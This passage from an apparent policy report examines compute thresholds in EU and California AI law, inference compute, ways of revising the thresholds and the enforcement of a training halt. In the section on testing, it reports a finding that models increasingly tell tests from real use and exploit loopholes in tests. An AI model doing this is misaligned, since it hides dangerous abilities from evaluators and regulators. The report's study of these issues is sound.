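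### Capable models below the line

DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024, is the best-known example of a capable model below the EU threshold. DeepSeek reported results close to those of GPT-4o, one of OpenAI's leading models at the time. The model has 671 billion weights but uses only 37 billion for each token, and its developers trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. By the usual rule of 6 FLOP per weight per token, that takes:

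6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

This is a third of the EU threshold and a thirtieth of California's.

A more recent example is Kimi K2.5, which another Chinese company, Moonshot, released in January 2026. It uses 32 billion weights per token. Moonshot trained the original Kimi K2 on 15.5 trillion tokens and then continued with about 15 trillion more, which took roughly 5.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP in total, not counting later stages of training whose compute Moonshot has not published. Moonshot reported scores close to those of the best American models on several tests.

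The EU can still regulate such models, because the Commission can designate a model at any size. But officials first have to notice the model and justify designating it, whereas a model above the threshold enters the category automatically. California's definition of a frontier model includes no equivalent power. The legislature did find, in *California SB 53* (2025), that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose catastrophic risks and need new legislation.

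Developers can also build on a model someone else has trained. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies a model takes on a provider's duties only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. This rule spares thousands of small firms from pointless paperwork, but it can also exempt a lot of training. If the original model took 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a company could use 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP to modify it, almost three times the compute of DeepSeek-V3's whole training run, without becoming a provider.

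### Calculation after training

Training compute doesn't include the compute used to run the finished model. Stockfish 8, an extreme case, had no neural network to train, yet its rating rose from 1903 to 3302 when Hippke let it search about 4,000 times as many positions per move. A training-compute threshold would not have distinguished the weak version from the superhuman one.

Language models can use extra calculation in a similar way, by reasoning for longer or by making many attempts. Suppose a model solves a certain problem 5% of the time and a program can check its answers, as it often can with computer code. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 50 succeeds is:

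1 − 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 92%

With a model the size of DeepSeek-V3, 50 attempts of 10,000 tokens each take about 3.7 × 10¹⁶ FLOP, roughly a 90-millionth of the compute used to train DeepSeek-V3.

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) finds that a growing share of the improvement in AI comes from techniques that developers apply after initial training, including extra computation when a model produces its answers. It also finds that larger initial training runs still help.

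*Beyond Training* (Ansari 2026) points out that the EU's threshold and the revoked US order attach no duty to inference. As an illustration, it suggests that a capability which takes 10²⁶ FLOP of training in a model that answers directly might take only 10²⁴ in one that makes repeated attempts or reasons at length. No experiment establishes that ratio in general. It probably varies widely between tasks, and repeated attempts help much less when nobody can tell a good answer from a bad one.

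Cost limits how far extra inference can be used to get around a training-compute threshold. A developer pays for training once, but users pay for extra inference on every question. Making 50 attempts at each question for millions of customers would take an enormous number of chips. *The Closing Window* notes that if dangerous uses require that much computation, they may be possible only on large clusters, which its proposed treaty would already monitor. These limits offer less protection against someone who needs only one answer, such as a working cyberattack.

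### The case for a crude filter

A compute threshold is easy to apply, and a developer can apply it before the model exists by estimating the total from the planned number of weights and tokens. The law firm Pinsent Masons notes that the AI Act relies on this, since its recitals treat training as requiring considerable planning. Tests of what a model can do have to wait until the model exists. Al Ramiah and colleagues add that such tests can miss dangers nobody has thought of, and defend compute as an indirect but objective substitute.

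The threshold also exempts most developers. Training with 10²⁶ FLOP costs $105 million, so a university or a small company can be confident, without hiring a lawyer, that California's law doesn't apply to it. Verification is the weak point because governments rely on developers' self-reported figures, as Ansari observes in the paper on hardware.

Sara Hooker, who proposed the idea of a hardware lottery, rejects even this limited role. In Ansari's summary, she argues that the relationship between training compute and risk is unstable, and that more compute doesn't always mean more risk. This is a strong objection to treating training compute as a measure of danger, but a weaker one to using it to choose which models to examine first, because the developers with the most compute can also adopt better methods. Compute accounted for most of the performance of the top-scoring models that Mertens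 and colleagues studied.

New capabilities therefore tend to appear first in the largest runs, which gives a government some warning. Grok 4 took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or 50 times the EU threshold. If the compute needed for its capabilities falls 3-fold a year, a developer could reproduce them below the EU threshold after 3.6 years. If it falls 60-fold a year, a developer could do so in just under a year. Getting below California's threshold would take about 18 months at the slower rate and 5 months at the faster one.

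This defence works much better for laws that require disclosure than for laws that prohibit training above a limit. Under a prohibition, nobody can learn from larger models what smaller ones will later be able to do, so a dangerous capability could first appear in a model just below the limit.

The case for a compute threshold is stronger in one respect when new methods help large training runs most, as the transformer did. Such methods widen the gap between large and small developers, so a regulator who watches only the large ones misses less.

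But the same pattern makes a compute threshold less stable. If Gundlach and colleagues' formula for the transformer's gain held at 10²⁶ FLOP, a transformer would need only about 2 × 10²² FLOP to match an LSTM trained with that much compute. A threshold written for LSTMs would have been too high by a factor of more than 4,000. Their experiments were far smaller, so this estimate shows only the direction of the effect. The compute needed for a given capability should fall more slowly as it gets smaller, because further methods of this kind save less at smaller scales. That would make it less likely that a home computer could ever train a model as capable as today's best. This is uncertain, however, because researchers limited to small machines may look harder for methods that suit small training runs.

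### Revising the number

The European Commission can change its threshold by a *delegated act*, which doesn't require the EU to pass a new law, but it has been slow to do so. *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reports that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to reduce the burden on their own companies, and that Yoshua Bengio was among the experts who supported a revision. *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (LexisNexis, 2026) lists a review among the Commission's priorities for the year. But in April Bertuzzi wrote that the Commission had not committed to a change, and the July version of the official text still had the old number.

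According to Ansari, Erben and colleagues propose raising the threshold to 10²⁶ FLOP and reviewing it periodically. The reviews would matter more than the new number, since a tenfold increase makes up for only 17 months of growth in the largest training runs. But frequent changes would make it harder for a company planning a run to know which duties will apply when the run finishes, and every review would give governments and companies another chance to lobby.

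A threshold set in dollars would adjust automatically as compute gets cheaper. The $100 million in New York's original test would buy about 9.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP at today's rental price, and about 7 × 10²⁶ after five years if FLOP per dollar improved by 49% a year. That is still much slower growth than the largest training runs have had. A dollar threshold would also be easier to manipulate than a compute threshold, because a company that owns its chips has some freedom in how it calculates the cost of a run.

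Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest that an expert panel use broad tests of capability to decide when to lower the threshold. The panel could lower it whenever a model reached a given score with less compute than any earlier model. This ties the threshold to evidence, but the panel would always be reacting to a model that had already been trained. Because capability tests are still imprecise, Al Ramiah and colleagues also want a substantial safety margin. If the compute needed for a given capability fell 3-fold a year, a limit set 100 times below the known danger level would last about four years. At 60-fold a year, it would last about 13 months. Such a margin would also outlaw many harmless models.

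The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* would have had a state agency set the compute threshold from 2027, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. Under SB 53, the state's Department of Technology may only advise legislators on changing which developers the law covers.

### Testing models, watching companies and monitoring use

Capability tests address the real concern directly, and EU law already uses capability as the criterion, presuming that a model meets it if its training compute is high enough. But these tests are hard to make reliable. Bengio and colleagues warn that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests, so testers could miss dangerous abilities. The result also depends on how much inference compute the testers use. In the earlier example, a tester who allowed one attempt would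 usually see a failure, while an attacker who made 50 would usually succeed. Thorough testing is expensive, so regulators would still need a way to choose which models to test, and training compute is an obvious candidate.

Company-level triggers avoid the problem of counting compute for each model. A rule for every developer above a certain size could cover the developer's efficient small models, internal systems and use of inference. California's revenue test is narrower, because it applies only to companies that have also crossed the compute threshold. A company with $10 billion in revenue and a very capable model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP has no duties under SB 53. Revenue alone would also be a poor trigger, because it would cover rich companies whose models pose little risk and miss a laboratory with a strong model and few customers.

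Governments could also regulate inference. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari assesses 20 ways to monitor, verify or restrict the use of models, and finds that 15 rely on technology that commercial providers already use. None would be adequate against a capable state that runs the model itself. Regulating inference would also intrude more on privacy than regulating training, because officials or cloud companies would have to examine what individual customers do. And people who download a model can run it on their own machines, beyond any provider's control.

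### What a lasting halt would need

A treaty that prohibits training above a limit becomes harder to enforce as the limit falls, because a violation needs fewer chips. Koopmanschap and Barten examine how easily inspectors could find hidden data centres of various sizes. The table combines their findings with the time each would take to perform a given amount of training, at 40% utilisation:

| H100 chips | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁶ FLOP | How easy it is to find |
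|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 3 days | 1 month | Difficult to conceal |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 1 month | 10 months | Mostly detectable, unless somebody hides it |
| 1,000 | 1 month | 10 months | 8 years | Cooling equipment like that of a hospital or hotel |
| 100 | 10 months | 8 years | 80 years | Fits in a 12-metre container |

The evidence for the dividing line is thin. It comes mainly from one program for classifying satellite images, which recognised every data centre in its sample above 10 megawatts (about the power of 10,000 H100s) and missed all those below. Intelligence agencies may do better. Still, if the compute needed for a dangerous model fell from 10²⁶ to 10²⁴ FLOP, a violator could use a shipping container of hardware instead of a data centre. At a 3-fold reduction each year, that fall would take a little over four years.

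Barnett concludes in *The Closing Window* that governments would probably have to restrict some AI research to restrain progress for more than a few months. How soon they would need to do so depends heavily on how fast the compute needed falls. In six months, it falls by a factor of 1.7 at the slow rate, which a modest safety margin would cover, and by almost 8 at the fast rate. A halt would probably slow this decline too, since nobody could train larger models for smaller ones to learn from. Nobody has measured by how much, and under most of these proposals researchers could still run experiments far larger than any Gundlach and colleagues tried.

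Barnett suggests tracking researchers and interviewing them regularly about their work. Relatively few people can advance the most capable models, so a government that recruited them for a secret programme might attract attention. But researchers could move to countries that refuse to cooperate, and states may not let foreign inspectors into classified laboratories. If AI systems can do the research themselves, restrictions on people will achieve much less.

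The older cases suggest two further problems with a ban on research. First, chess programs improved through many small changes that each looked harmless and needed little equipment, so a ban would have had to cover a great deal of ordinary programming. Second, Gomory's cuts and Gallager's codes were published decades before anyone made good use of them. A ban on new research would leave ideas like these available for a programmer to find and make work.
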